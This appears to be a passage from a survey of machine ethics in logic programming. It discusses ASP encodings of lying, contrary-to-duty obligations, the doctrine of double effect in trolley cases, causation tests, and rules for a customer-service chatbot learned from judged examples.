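In *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) applied ASP to a harder case, based on Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists ask Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. Under more pressure, he says Ramon is in the cemetery. Pablo thinks this is also false, but Ramon is there, and the Falangists kill him.

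Icard and colleagues used the solver clingo to evaluate both lies under five theories:

| Theory | Madrid | Cemetery |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is never permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| You may lie to people who don't deserve the truth, such as hostile questioners | permissible | permissible |
| You may lie to them only if lying has a better outcome than honesty | permissible | impermissible |
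| Judge each lie by its immediate expected utility | permissible | impermissible |
| Judge the lies by the actual total utility of both | impermissible | impermissible |

The second and third theories separate two ideas that Ganascia's version of Constant had combined. Whether someone deserves the truth now depends on their hostility, so the innocent neighbor would deserve it. The outcome of the lie is a separate condition, which also covers Kant's point that a lie can get your friend killed.

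The verdicts that distinguish the two lies are harder to explain. Given Pablo's beliefs, both lies protect Ramon. In fact, an honest answer would have sent the Falangists to the family's house, where Ramon wasn't. Approving of the first lie because it protects Ramon and condemning the second because he dies seems to require judging the first by Pablo's beliefs and the second by the facts. This is especially strange for a theory about expected utility, since Pablo didn't expect the second lie to hurt anyone. The program also includes other harms, such as what happens if the Falangists lose patience, and these might account for some of the difference.

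### Whether programming a theory reveals its assumptions

Ganascia argues that programming a theory makes its assumptions explicit. As evidence, he points out that Kant treats speech as a public act, while Constant treats it as communication between particular people. In the Kantian program, `tell` therefore takes the speaker and what they say as arguments, but not the hearer. Constant's program needs a hearer because it has to represent who deserves the truth.

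This is a real difference between the programs, and it matters more than Ganascia suggests. Suppose we add a hearer to the Kantian program:

```
untrust(P, H) :- maxim(P, H, lie).
trust(P, H) :- person(P), person(H), not untrust(P, H).
ideal_world :- trust(P, H).
```

"I" can now adopt the maxim of lying only to murderers. If everyone does the same, murderers can't trust anyone, but other people can still trust each other. The world is ideal and the lie is permissible. The Kantian verdict therefore depended on leaving the hearer out of the maxim. Whether Kant would leave the hearer out has to be determined from his writings, not from the program. Wright's reading gives some support for leaving the hearer out, since testimony in court is a public act.

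Wright objects that the answer sets of the Aristotelian and Kantian programs merely reflect the choices Ganascia made in writing them. In one sense, the conclusion of any valid argument depends on its premises in the same way. The exercise can still be useful if the premises look harmless and the conclusion is surprising. But most of the assumptions we have found are in the programs and not in the theories. Aristotle didn't hold that lying and murder are each worse than the other, and Kant didn't hold that a world is ideal if you can't trust somebody.

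Writing and running the programs didn't automatically expose these assumptions either. Ganascia tested his code with a solver and still described Constant's program as if it didn't rank lying above murder. Changing one condition and seeing the verdict reverse exposes the ranking. This kind of experiment is much easier with a program than with an essay, which is probably the best argument for Ganascia's method. It works better on cases the programmer didn't have in mind, such as the friend who has slipped out of the house, because nobody has yet adjusted the rules to give the expected answer.

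## Duties that are violated and duties that do not apply

Ganascia's programs work out what "I" ought to do, and "I" then does it. People often fail to do what they ought to, which usually gives them new duties, such as a duty to apologize. A program that judges what people have done has to represent both the violations and the new duties.

The standard example is a set of rules for holiday cottages, which comes from the computer scientists Prakken and Sergot:

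1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Suppose you put up a white fence around a cottage inland, and your sister puts one up around a cottage by the sea. Your sister has done nothing wrong, because rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, so rule 1 doesn't apply to her. You have broken rule 1, and by painting the fence white you only avoided breaking rule 2 as well. You should probably take the fence down and pay any fine. Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it arises because someone has violated another obligation.

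If rule 2 were also written as an exception, "There must be no fence, unless it is white", a white fence would break no rule. But the fence itself is still undesirable, and Hatschka and colleagues describe painting it white as "the least thing to do to set things right".

Parent includes a test for telling violated duties from duties that do not apply. A specific obligation can override a general one only if its condition could hold while everyone obeyed the general one. You can have asparagus without eating with your fingers, so the rule about asparagus can override the rule against eating with your fingers. In "Do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently," the second part doesn't override the first, because nobody can kill while obeying the first. The test is meant for pairs of obligations, and some permissions fail it even though they are real exceptions. For example, "White fences are allowed"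 would be a real exception to a ban on fences, but nobody can have a white fence while obeying the ban.

Governatori and Rotolo (2006) instead view contrary-to-duty obligations as a special kind of exception. But their logic has a separate connective for obligations that repair a violation, so they don't treat them like other exceptions either.

### Standard deontic logic and Jones's neighbors

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to classical propositional logic. Op means that p is obligatory, or ought to be the case. An act is forbidden if O¬p and permitted if ¬O¬p. The logic has two axioms and one rule of its own:

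- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Op → ¬O¬p, which means that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden
- If p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

In terms of possible worlds, Op is true if p holds in every world that is ideal from the standpoint of ours, and there is always at least one such world. Nobody breaks rules in an ideal world, so it is hard to use ideal worlds to describe what someone should do after breaking a rule.

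In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a case of this kind:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. The most literal translation is

O go
O(go → tell)
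¬go → O¬tell
¬go

The first two lines imply O tell, by the first axiom. The last two imply O¬tell, by modus ponens. The second axiom doesn't allow both, so the four sentences contradict each other.

Sentences 2 and 3 have different forms in this translation, and giving them the same form would make one of them redundant. If we write sentence 2 as go → O tell, it follows from sentence 4, since a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If we write sentence 3 as O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from sentence 1, because ¬go → ¬tell is true in every world where Jones goes. For the same reason, sentence 1 also implies O(¬go → tell), so on this reading Jones also ought to tell them he is coming if he stays at home.

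The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the operator, the conditional or the treatment of time. Changing the treatment of time might resolve the Jones case. Perhaps his duty to go lapses once it is too late to leave, and his duty not to say he is coming begins then. But Prakken and Sergot object that a violation and the duty it creates can be simultaneous. In the fence example, you break rule 1 for as long as the fence stands, and the fence must be white that whole time.

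The cottage rules also produce a contradiction. If there is a fence, it ought to be white. A white fence is a fence, so there ought to be a fence, which contradicts rule 1. Hansson's conditional obligation avoids contradictions like this one, but makes it hard to derive what someone who has broken a rule actually ought to do. Since standard deontic logic is monotonic, learning that the cottage is by the sea can't remove the prohibition on fences.

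Another famous puzzle comes from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, who wrote about prima facie duties). Suppose you ought to mail a letter. In every world where you mail it, you mail it or burn it, so O mail implies O(mail ∨ burn). You could satisfy this second obligation by burning the letter. One can reply that this is true but misleading, since burning the letter would still violate the obligation to mail it. The reply is weaker if you have already failed to mail the letter, because you are still obligated to mail it or burn it, and burning it would satisfy that obligation.

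### Norms as penalties

In slightly simplified form, the common core of Hatschka and colleagues' programs is:

```
o(X) | -o(X) :- act(X).
f(X) | -f(X) :- act(X).
do(X) | -do(X) :- act(X).
:- o(X), f(X).
:- o(X), -do(X).
:- f(X), do(X).
:~ o(X). [1:1]
:~ f(X). [1:1]
```

The first three lines make the guesses, and the constraints leave four combinations for each act. An act can be obligatory and done, forbidden and not done, or neither obligatory nor forbidden, in which case the agent may do it or not. The last two lines are the small penalties against unnecessary duties.

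The norms themselves are further weak constraints. Hatschka and colleagues use different patterns for an obligation with an exception and for a contrary-to-duty obligation:

```
:~ -o(a), not exception. [1:2]
:~ -do(a), -o(b). [1:2]
```

The first line imposes a penalty if `a` isn't obligatory and no exception is known. The second imposes one if the agent doesn't do `a` and `b` isn't obligatory. Only the pattern for exceptions contains default negation.

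With these patterns, we can write the cottage rules as

```
act(fence). act(white).
do(fence) :- do(white).
:~ -f(fence), not sea. [1:2]
:~ do(fence), -o(white), not sea. [1:2]
```

where `white` stands for having a white fence. Rule 3 appears as `not sea` in both weak constraints, because a fence by the sea doesn't have to be white either. The program gives these results:

| Facts added | In every best answer set | Penalty at level 2 |
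|---|---|---|
| none | `f(fence)`, `-do(fence)` | 0 |
| `do(fence)` | `-f(fence)`, `o(white)` | 1 |
| `do(fence)`, `-do(white)` | `-f(fence)`, `-o(white)` | 2 |
| `sea`, `do(fence)` | `-f(fence)`, `-o(white)` | 0 |

The program correctly requires white paint inland but not by the sea. However, `-f(fence)` means that the fence isn't forbidden. The core excludes every answer set in which you do something forbidden, so once you have built the fence, the program has to drop the prohibition. An unpainted fence breaks two rules inland and none by the sea, yet apart from `sea`, the same atoms describe both cases, and only the penalties differ.

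The same thing happens to Jones. His three norms become

```
:~ -o(go). [1:2]
:~ do(go), -o(tell). [1:2]
:~ -do(go), -f(tell). [1:2]
```

If we leave his choice open, the best answer set has him go and tell his neighbors, with both acts obligatory. If we add `-do(go)`, the best answer set contains `f(tell)`, as it should, but it also contains `-o(go)`, and only a penalty of 1 still reflects his duty to go.

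A penalty doesn't prove that someone did wrong, either. In Plato's dilemma, the parent who misses dinner to help a child in an emergency also incurs one. One could distinguish this case from Jones's by running the program again without the facts about what the agent did. The parent had no option with a lower penalty, whereas Jones would have incurred no penalty at level 2 if he had gone. A reasonable definition would then be that an agent violates a duty that holds all things considered when they incur a higher penalty than necessary.

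### Constraints that switch off

Gupta and colleagues write an obligation as an ordinary constraint. "Jones ought to go" would be `:- not go.`, which rejects every answer set in which he doesn't go. If he stays at home, this leaves no answer set at all. They therefore add a condition that drops the constraint when he violates it:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
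```

The first line is a constraint written as a loop, and it has no effect once another line establishes `-go`. If we add `tell | -tell.` to let the solver choose whether Jones tells his neighbors, the third line forces `-tell`, and the only answer set is {-go, -tell}. The contradiction is gone, but the answer set doesn't show that Jones ought to have gone, and it would be the same without the first line.

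The encoding has a problem even before Jones decides. Suppose we replace the last line with `go | -go.`, so that he can do either. As Gupta and colleagues observe, there are two acceptable outcomes: he goes and tells them, or he stays at home and doesn't. The program has no preference for the first. The line that represents his duty only requires that he go or not go. By the same method, a duty to stay at home would be

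```
go :- not -go, not go.
```

which excludes exactly the same answer sets. So these programs don't distinguish a duty to go from a duty not to.

Gupta and colleagues also give a longer version of the program, which derives the atom `ignore_obligation` when Jones stays at home. The atom marks which of the two outcomes involves ignoring a duty, but it doesn't show whether Jones violated the duty or the duty didn't apply, because they use the same device for both. In their program about table manners, being served asparagus switches off the rule against eating with fingers, just as staying at home switches off Jones's duty. They treat inability the same way. If you owe a friend ten dollars and have just gambled away all your money, being broke switches off the obligation to pay, which seems lenient.

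The paper's longest example, about a borrowed car, separates some of these cases. The borrower should return the car by noon, but illness is an excuse. If he is sick and returns it at 2 p.m., the answer set contains `fail_to_return_by_noon`. If he returns it at 2 p.m. without an excuse, nothing supports that atom, so the program has no answer set and cannot represent the case.

Their translation also gives "it ought to be that if Q, then p" and "if Q, it ought to be that p" the same constraint:

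```
:- q, not p.
```

Chisholm's second and third sentences differ in this way. Gupta and colleagues say the two forms coincide only by chance, and that they differ in which world Q describes. In the first form, Q and p both concern a world in which people meet their obligations, while in the second, Q concerns the actual world. This explains the difference well, but the constraint does not represent it, because the program has a single atom for whether Jones goes and nothing to mark which world that atom describes.

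### Keeping the duty after the violation

In 2023, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, proposed a logic in which an obligation can survive its own violation. Equilibrium logic is a way of defining answer sets for arbitrary logical formulas, and they extend it with obligations and prohibitions. As a program, it uses three separate atoms for any act P: `h(P)` means that P holds in fact, `ob(P)` that it is obligatory and `fb(P)` that it is forbidden. The second axiom of standard deontic logic gives way to a weaker constraint:

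```
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

An act can't be both obligatory and forbidden while it is unknown whether it happened. Once that is known, the agent has already violated either the obligation or the prohibition, and the program can keep both. The cottage rules become

```
fb(fence) :- not -fb(fence).
-fb(fence) :- sea.
ob(white) :- fb(fence), h(fence).
h(fence) :- h(white).
ob(fence) :- ob(white).
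```

With no further facts, the fence is forbidden. If you build one inland, the answer set is `{h(fence), fb(fence), ob(white), ob(fence)}`. The fence exists but is still forbidden, and it ought to be white. It is also obligatory, because a white fence is a fence. The weaker constraint allows the fence to be both forbidden and obligatory now that it exists. By the sea, the program derives `-fb(fence)`, and neither the prohibition nor the duty to have a white fence applies.

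The program can now derive a fine:

```
ob(pay_fine) :- fb(fence), h(fence).
```

If building the fence removed the prohibition, you would never have to pay. Cabalar and colleagues call this the drowning problem. Parent traces it to Prakken and Sergot's *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996), where they raised it as an objection to earlier solutions based on non-monotonic logic.

The weaker constraint still gives strange results. Suppose we add the natural rule that forbidding a fence also forbids a white fence. If you build a fence and nobody records its color, a white fence is both obligatory and forbidden, and the program has no answer set. Cabalar and colleagues fix this by applying the new rule only if nobody has violated the prohibition on fences.

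Cabalar and Moar built *deolingo*, a solver for this logic, on top of clingo. Its input language has separate expressions for violated and fulfilled obligations, and the solver can explain its conclusions in English, for instance that a fence is permitted because the cottage is by the sea.

For conditional obligations, Cabalar and colleagues use one rule that depends on what happened and another that depends on what ought to happen. Applied to Jones, this gives

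```
ob(go).
ob(tell) :- h(go).
ob(tell) :- ob(go), not -h(go).
fb(tell) :- -h(go).
```

Before Jones decides, he ought to go and ought to tell his neighbors. If we add `-h(go)`, the third line no longer applies, and he ought not to tell them. (The `not` carries its usual risk. If Jones has no intention of going but nobody has recorded that he won't, the program has him announce a visit that he won't make.)

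After he stays at home, the three encodings contain the following:

| Encoding | Main atoms | Record that he ought to have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Hatschka and colleagues | `-do(go)`, `-o(go)`, `f(tell)` | a penalty of 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues, short version | `-go`, `-tell` | none |
| Cabalar and colleagues | `-h(go)`, `ob(go)`, `fb(tell)` | `ob(go)` |

Keeping a violated duty in force causes a problem in the logic of Cabalar and colleagues, where two obligations always combine into an obligation to do both. Jones ought to go and ought not to tell his neighbors, so he ought to go without telling them, which Chisholm's second sentence rules out. Logicians call this result pragmatic oddity. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, avoid it by combining obligations only when each is independent of the violation of the others. Jones has a duty not to tell only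 because he violated his duty to go, so their rule wouldn't combine the two.

One might also say that Jones no longer ought to go, but ought to have gone. Expressing that distinction requires a logic that represents time. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, by Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, combines the deontic logic with a temporal one.

### Alf Ross's letter as a program

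In the method of Hatschka and colleagues, the duty to mail the letter is

```
:~ -o(mail). [1:2]
```

The two best answer sets both contain `o(mail)` but not `o(burn)`, and they differ only in whether you also burn the letter. A constraint against both mailing and burning the letter removes the answer set in which you burn it.

Now suppose you can't mail the letter, and we add `-do(mail)`. You incur a penalty, but you still have no duty to burn anything. If someone had separately written a norm to mail or burn the letter,

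```
:~ -o(mail), -o(burn). [1:2]
```

the solver would now make burning it obligatory. The disjunctive duty therefore isn't a consequence of the duty to mail in this method, which seems right.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the puzzle "is really not a paradox". They change it slightly, to the claim that a mailed letter is posted or burned, and write this as two rules:

```
post :- mail.
burn :- mail.
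```

They then object that the second rule never had any basis. That is true, but under these rules a mailed letter is both posted and burned, which isn't part of the puzzle. The original inference doesn't need a premise about what happens to mailed letters, since "mail or burn" follows from "mail" by logic alone. Their own translation doesn't block the inference either. A duty to mail or burn the letter would be the constraint `:- not mail, not burn.`, and every answer set that meets the duty to mail also meets this one.

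Cabalar and colleagues read O(mail ∨ burn) as "you ought to mail the letter or you ought to burn it". This statement follows from the duty to mail the letter, but it is harmless because it doesn't leave you with a duty to burn the letter if you can't mail it. They acknowledge that their logic is less expressive about disjunctive obligations. If you promised your neighbor one of two horses, the logic can't express your duty to give one or the other without implying that you ought to give a particular one.

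### How much default negation does

In the program for Jones by Cabalar and colleagues, only the third line contains `not`. If we delete that line, the program still has no contradiction after Jones stays at home, and it still contains both `ob(go)` and `fb(tell)`. The program therefore solves Chisholm's puzzle by using separate atoms for what Jones ought to do and what he does, and rules that run in only one direction, rather than by using default negation. The deleted line matters earlier, when Jones is still expected to go and should tell his neighbors he is coming.

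The seaside exception does need default negation, or something like it, because the prohibition has to hold until someone mentions the sea. Piazza and Sabatini (2025) make a similar division in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*. They hold that classical logic suits the yes-or-no question of whether someone observed or violated a norm, while reasoning about how new circumstances override norms requires a non-monotonic logic.

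A programmer who uses `not` for violations as well might write

```
ob(go) :- not -h(go).
```

This means Jones ought to go unless he doesn't go. Anyone could then get rid of a duty by violating it, and a person who never did anything they ought to would have no duties at all.

It isn't always obvious which treatment a rule needs. In *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, Hatschka (2022) gives the example of breaking a window to reach an injured person, and thinks the emergency lifts the prohibition. If so, the rescuer hasn't violated anything. But many people would think the rescuer should at least offer to pay for the glass, and a program would need a separate rule for that. The lie to the murderer raises the same question, because a program that recorded it as a violation might also require an apology to him.

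## Actions, causes and the doctrine of double effect

When a rescuer breaks a window to reach an injured person, the damage is a means to the rescue. If she goes in by the door and the draft shatters the window, the damage is a side effect. Many people think this difference matters a great deal when the harm is a death. To apply the distinction, a program has to work out what an action causes. Ganascia's programs about lying couldn't do this, because he wrote in the consequences of each answer by hand.

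### What stays the same

A theory of what actions change also has to cover what they leave alone. Suppose a window is intact and you open the door. The window is obviously still intact afterward, but in first-order logic this doesn't follow without a premise that opening the door leaves windows intact. With 100 actions and 100 conditions, you might need close to 10,000 premises of this kind. This is the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCarthy and Hayes needed a defeasible principle of inertia, which presumes that a condition doesn't change unless events require it to. In ASP this takes one rule:

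```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T).
```

Here `clipped(F,T)` means that something ends the condition F at time T.

Inertia is easy to formalize incorrectly. In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale published a counterexample now known as the Yale shooting problem. A gun is loaded and Fred is alive. Someone waits a minute and then shoots Fred. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, so Fred should die. But circumscription keeps the histories with the fewest departures from inertia. In one, the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. In another, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each contains one change that inertia wouldn't predict, so we have no reason to discard either and can't conclude that Fred dies.

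The second history is silly because nothing unloaded the gun. An ASP program can exclude it by requiring a cause for each change:

```
holds(alive,0). holds(loaded,0). occurs(shoot,1).
clipped(alive,T) :- occurs(shoot,T), holds(loaded,T).
```

No rule has `clipped(loaded,T)` as its head, so in the only answer set the gun is still loaded at time 1 and Fred is dead at time 2.

Using ASP doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose we replace the rule about shooting with three lines that let the solver choose what changes, and charge it for each change:

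```
clipped(F,T) | -clipped(F,T) :- holds(F,T).
:- occurs(shoot,T), holds(loaded,T), not clipped(alive,T).
:~ clipped(F,T). [1:1]
```

The program now has two best answer sets, each with a penalty of 1, and Fred survives in one of them. The constraint only rules out answer sets in which the gun is loaded and Fred survives, so the solver can satisfy it by changing either fact.

### The trolley cases as a program

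Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 as a way for logic programs to reason about events and their effects. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, wrote a version in ASP. In shortened form, its main rules are:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T).
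clipped(F,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,neg(F)).
missing(E,T) :- precondition(F,E), not holds(F,T).
occurs(E,T) :- automatic(E), not missing(E,T), not overtaken(E,T).
```

An event starts some conditions and ends others, and conditions otherwise persist. An automatic event, such as a crash, occurs as soon as all its preconditions hold, unless another event takes priority. An action also needs someone to perform it. (A train's position is exempt from inertia, since otherwise a moving train would also stay where it was.)

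Berreby and colleagues applied these rules to the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. A train is heading for five workers. In one case, you can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can push an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker but stop the train. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject pushing the onlooker.

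In the program, the train starts on section 0 of the main track. The workers are on section 4, and the lone person is on section 3 of the side track. If you push the onlooker onto section 2, the train hits him there and stops. If you pull the switch, the train runs along the side track until it hits the lone person. (In the printed output, the train is briefly on both tracks after you pull the switch. The workers survive only because its movement along the side track takes priority.)

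Berreby and colleagues define causation by tracing chains of events and conditions. An event causes a condition if it starts that condition, and a condition causes an event if the event occurs and requires that condition. They prefer this definition to asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway. For example, if Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own, Suzy caused the bottle to break even though it would have broken without her.

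Preventing is harder to define because it involves something that didn't happen. One event prevents another if it ends a condition that the other needs, directly or through a chain, and the other event never occurs even though its remaining preconditions hold. Throwing the switch prevents the crash with the workers by taking the train off the main track.

### The clauses of the doctrine

The doctrine of double effect permits an act with both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

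1. The act is good or neutral in itself.
2. The bad effect isn't a means to the good one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least equivalent to the bad one.

Berreby and colleagues combine the second and third, on the ground that using something as a means amounts to intending it. Since good can come from causing good events or preventing bad ones, this takes four rules. The one that matters here comes to this:

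```
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), bad(E1), bad(E2),
                      consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2).
```

An act is impermissible if it causes one bad event that prevents another. Pushing the onlooker causes a fatal crash that prevents the train from hitting the workers, so it is impermissible. Pulling the switch also causes a fatal crash, but that crash doesn't save anyone, because the workers are safe once the train leaves the main track. The program therefore permits pulling the switch and forbids pushing the onlooker, which matches most people's judgments.

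Because the program combines the conditions, it can permit an act intended to kill someone. Suppose you pull the switch because you hate the man on the side track and want to kill him. The program permits this because his death isn't a means to saving the workers.

The fourth condition has a different problem, because its rules compare one bad event with one good event at a time. An act that kills two people, saves five in one place and saves one elsewhere is impermissible, because the two deaths outnumber the one person saved there. The program must also choose between the switch and the push, with no option to do nothing.

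Berreby and colleagues also point out that this version hardly needs ASP and that other logic programming tools could handle it. The version uses default negation for inertia and prevention, but this never produces competing answer sets for the same action.

### One more piece of track

The description of the tracks contains nothing about right and wrong. But suppose we add one line to it:

```
effect(run(train,side(3)), on(train,main(4))).
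```

The side track now rejoins the main one where the workers are standing. If you pull the switch, the train still hits the lone person on section 3 and stops before the new piece of track, so that person dies and the five workers live, as before. But the crash now ends a condition that would have led the train to the workers, so by the definition of preventing, the crash into the lone person prevents a crash into the workers. Pulling the switch is therefore impermissible. Since the push is impermissible too, the program has no answer set.

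This isn't a mistake in the program. Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced a similar case in 1985 and thought that an extra piece of track couldn't make a major moral difference. Frances Kamm responded with a doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something because it will have a certain effect from doing it in order to produce that effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalizes both doctrines in a first-order modal logic instead of ASP.

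Someone could check where the track leads by going to look, but other choices in the description can't be checked that way. For example, one could write that pulling the switch itself kills the lone person, instead of writing that it moves the train. The act would then be bad in itself and violate the first condition. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticize earlier programs for doing this, including one from 2020 by Raynaldio Limarga and colleagues, because it in effect equates pulling a lever with shooting someone. They are probably right, but the two descriptions differ in where the act ends and its consequences begin, not in who dies or how.

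The lie to the murderer raises the same issue. Berreby and colleagues treat pushing as neutral in itself but mention lying as an act that is not neutral. If we describe the act as lying, the first condition forbids it. We could instead describe it neutrally, as uttering a sentence that gives the murderer a false belief. But if the false belief counts as a harm, it is a bad event that prevents a murder, and the rule about means forbids the act. To permit the lie, a programmer has to describe it as neutral and also decide that deceiving a murderer doesn't harm him, which means answering most of the original moral question before running the program.

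*Embedded ethics* tests formal models of three ethical frameworks on a dilemma about a drone and concludes that formalization helps to locate such subjective choices more precisely. This seems right about the trolley problem, where one can point to the line of code that changed the verdict.

### One case, several theories

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the program into four parts, so that one can change the moral theory without changing the facts. The first part represents what happens, and the second represents what causes what. The third is a theory of the good, which assigns values to events, and the fourth is a theory of the right, which determines whether an act is permissible.

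In one example, a doctor has three experimental treatments. For every 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills.

Berreby and colleagues judge the treatments by eight principles and two theories of the good. In the first theory, cures count for a treatment, deaths count against it, and patients whose condition doesn't change count for nothing. The second considers only whether an event violates the right to life. These are the treatments each principle permits:

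| Principle | Good as helpfulness | Good as respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | all | all |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least match costs | Beta, Gamma | all |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all | all |
| No killing | none | none |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | none | none |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

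Under the second theory, act utilitarianism ranks Alpha first instead of Gamma because any event that involves people without violating their right to life counts as good. Alpha therefore gets 65 points for the 65 patients it doesn't affect. The totals for Alpha, Beta and Gamma change from −5, 5 and 20 to 60, 50 and 40, which reverses the ranking. Someone who believes in a right to life probably wouldn't recommend Alpha, which cures the fewest people and kills more than it cures.

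The Kantian rule forbids any act that affects someone in a way the agent wasn't aiming at, which has little to do with using people as means. The doctor aims only to cure, so the rule would forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and had no effect on the last.

Double effect rules out Gamma because one line makes the deaths a cause of cures. If we delete that line and attribute all 50 cures directly to the drug, the doctrine permits Gamma under both theories, even though the numbers of cures and deaths stay the same.

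### Causing a murder or enabling it

Unlike a falling rock or a runaway train, the murderer at the door chooses to kill. But in the 2017 program, a chain of causes can pass through another person's action. Telling the murderer the truth therefore causes the murder, so the rule against killing forbids telling the truth.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, distinguish causing an automatic event from enabling someone's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action, but Pat causes the harm. With this definition, telling the murderer the truth only enables the murder, so a rule against causing deaths no longer forbids telling him. Berreby and colleagues think enabling can still be wrong, as when someone knowingly gives a cocktail to an alcoholic, so a programmer who adopts their definition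 has to write a separate rule about enabling.

They also test whether an outcome would have happened whatever anyone did. Such inevitability usually reduces responsibility, though they doubt that it excuses a member of the mob who says someone else would have committed the murder.

### Proving that a program matches a definition

Sarmiento and colleagues address cases with more causes than necessary to produce the harm. Two factories, one making speakers and the other medicines, discharge wastewater into a lake, and either discharge is enough to leave a village without drinking water. If both start production at once, the village loses its water, but it would also have lost it if only one had started. A test that counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it therefore implies that neither factory caused the harm.

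They instead use the NESS test, which comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each factory is a necessary element of such a set, so both are causes. If the speaker factory starts earlier and its waste has already polluted the lake, that factory is the only cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues define this test for sequences of events, including simultaneous ones, and translate it into ASP. They prove that the translation is sound and complete, so the program derives that one event caused another exactly when the definition implies it. This proof rules out programming errors of the kind that affected the Kantian program about lying, but it doesn't show that the definition is right. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the plain NESS test needs a further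 condition. If a second assassin will shoot and kill the victim unless the first assassin shoots, the plain test counts the first assassin's shooting as a cause of death, but if she didn't shoot, it would count that as a cause too. The added condition compares the paths by which shooting and not shooting lead to the death.

The proof also doesn't cover prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave for later work. The verdict on the switch depends on prevention, so their program can't yet replace the 2015 one.

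### Situations and plans

Limarga's group uses the situation calculus, in which a situation is a history of actions. Each condition has an axiom under which the condition holds after an action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. Like the completion of a program, this solves the frame problem in classical logic, but adding a new action that affects the condition requires rewriting its axiom.

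Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus*, also represent what the agent knows. In their example, a car is about to hit a pedestrian and could swerve into a side road, but it does not know that two more people are crossing there. If the car can check the side road first, it can make a better choice.

Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, judge whole plans. In their example, a building is on fire, and a robot can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building gets worse while it burns. If injuries and damage both count as harms, a principle against causing new harm permits only plans that start with the evacuation. A principle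 of removing existing harm permits only plans that start with putting out the fire, so a principle that requires both permits no plan.

The damage counts as existing harm because the description starts when the building is already on fire. If the description started a minute earlier, the damage would be new harm, and the first principle would apply to it as well.

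## Tests with learned rules, game-playing agents and language models

Most of the programs described so far have been tested on only one or two cases, usually the ones the rules were written to handle. A few researchers have gone further by having a computer learn the rules from examples, using rules to control an agent's actions, or combining a logic with a language model. Some of this work uses alternatives to answer set programming (ASP), which helps in judging how much the results depend on ASP itself.

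### Learning rules from judged replies

Inductive logic programming starts with background knowledge and positive and negative examples. It looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In 2019, Dyoub and colleagues applied it to their customer service chatbot. In their design, a trainer types in a customer's request, a reply, and a verdict on the reply. The system turns these into facts and passes them to ILED, a learning program that takes cases one at a time and revises its rules when a new case doesn't fit.

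Their worked example has six cases. In the first, the reply promotes a product as a healthy way to lose weight, no evidence supports this, and the trainer marks the reply as unethical. The learner's first guess is

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X).
```

which condemns every answer. In the second case, evidence supports the reply and the trainer accepts it, so the learner revises the rule:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X).
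```

Only two cases lie behind this rule. In the third case, the reply tells the customer that people who don't use the product get fat. It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it as unethical. The fourth reply exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The learner then adds a second rule:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X).
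```

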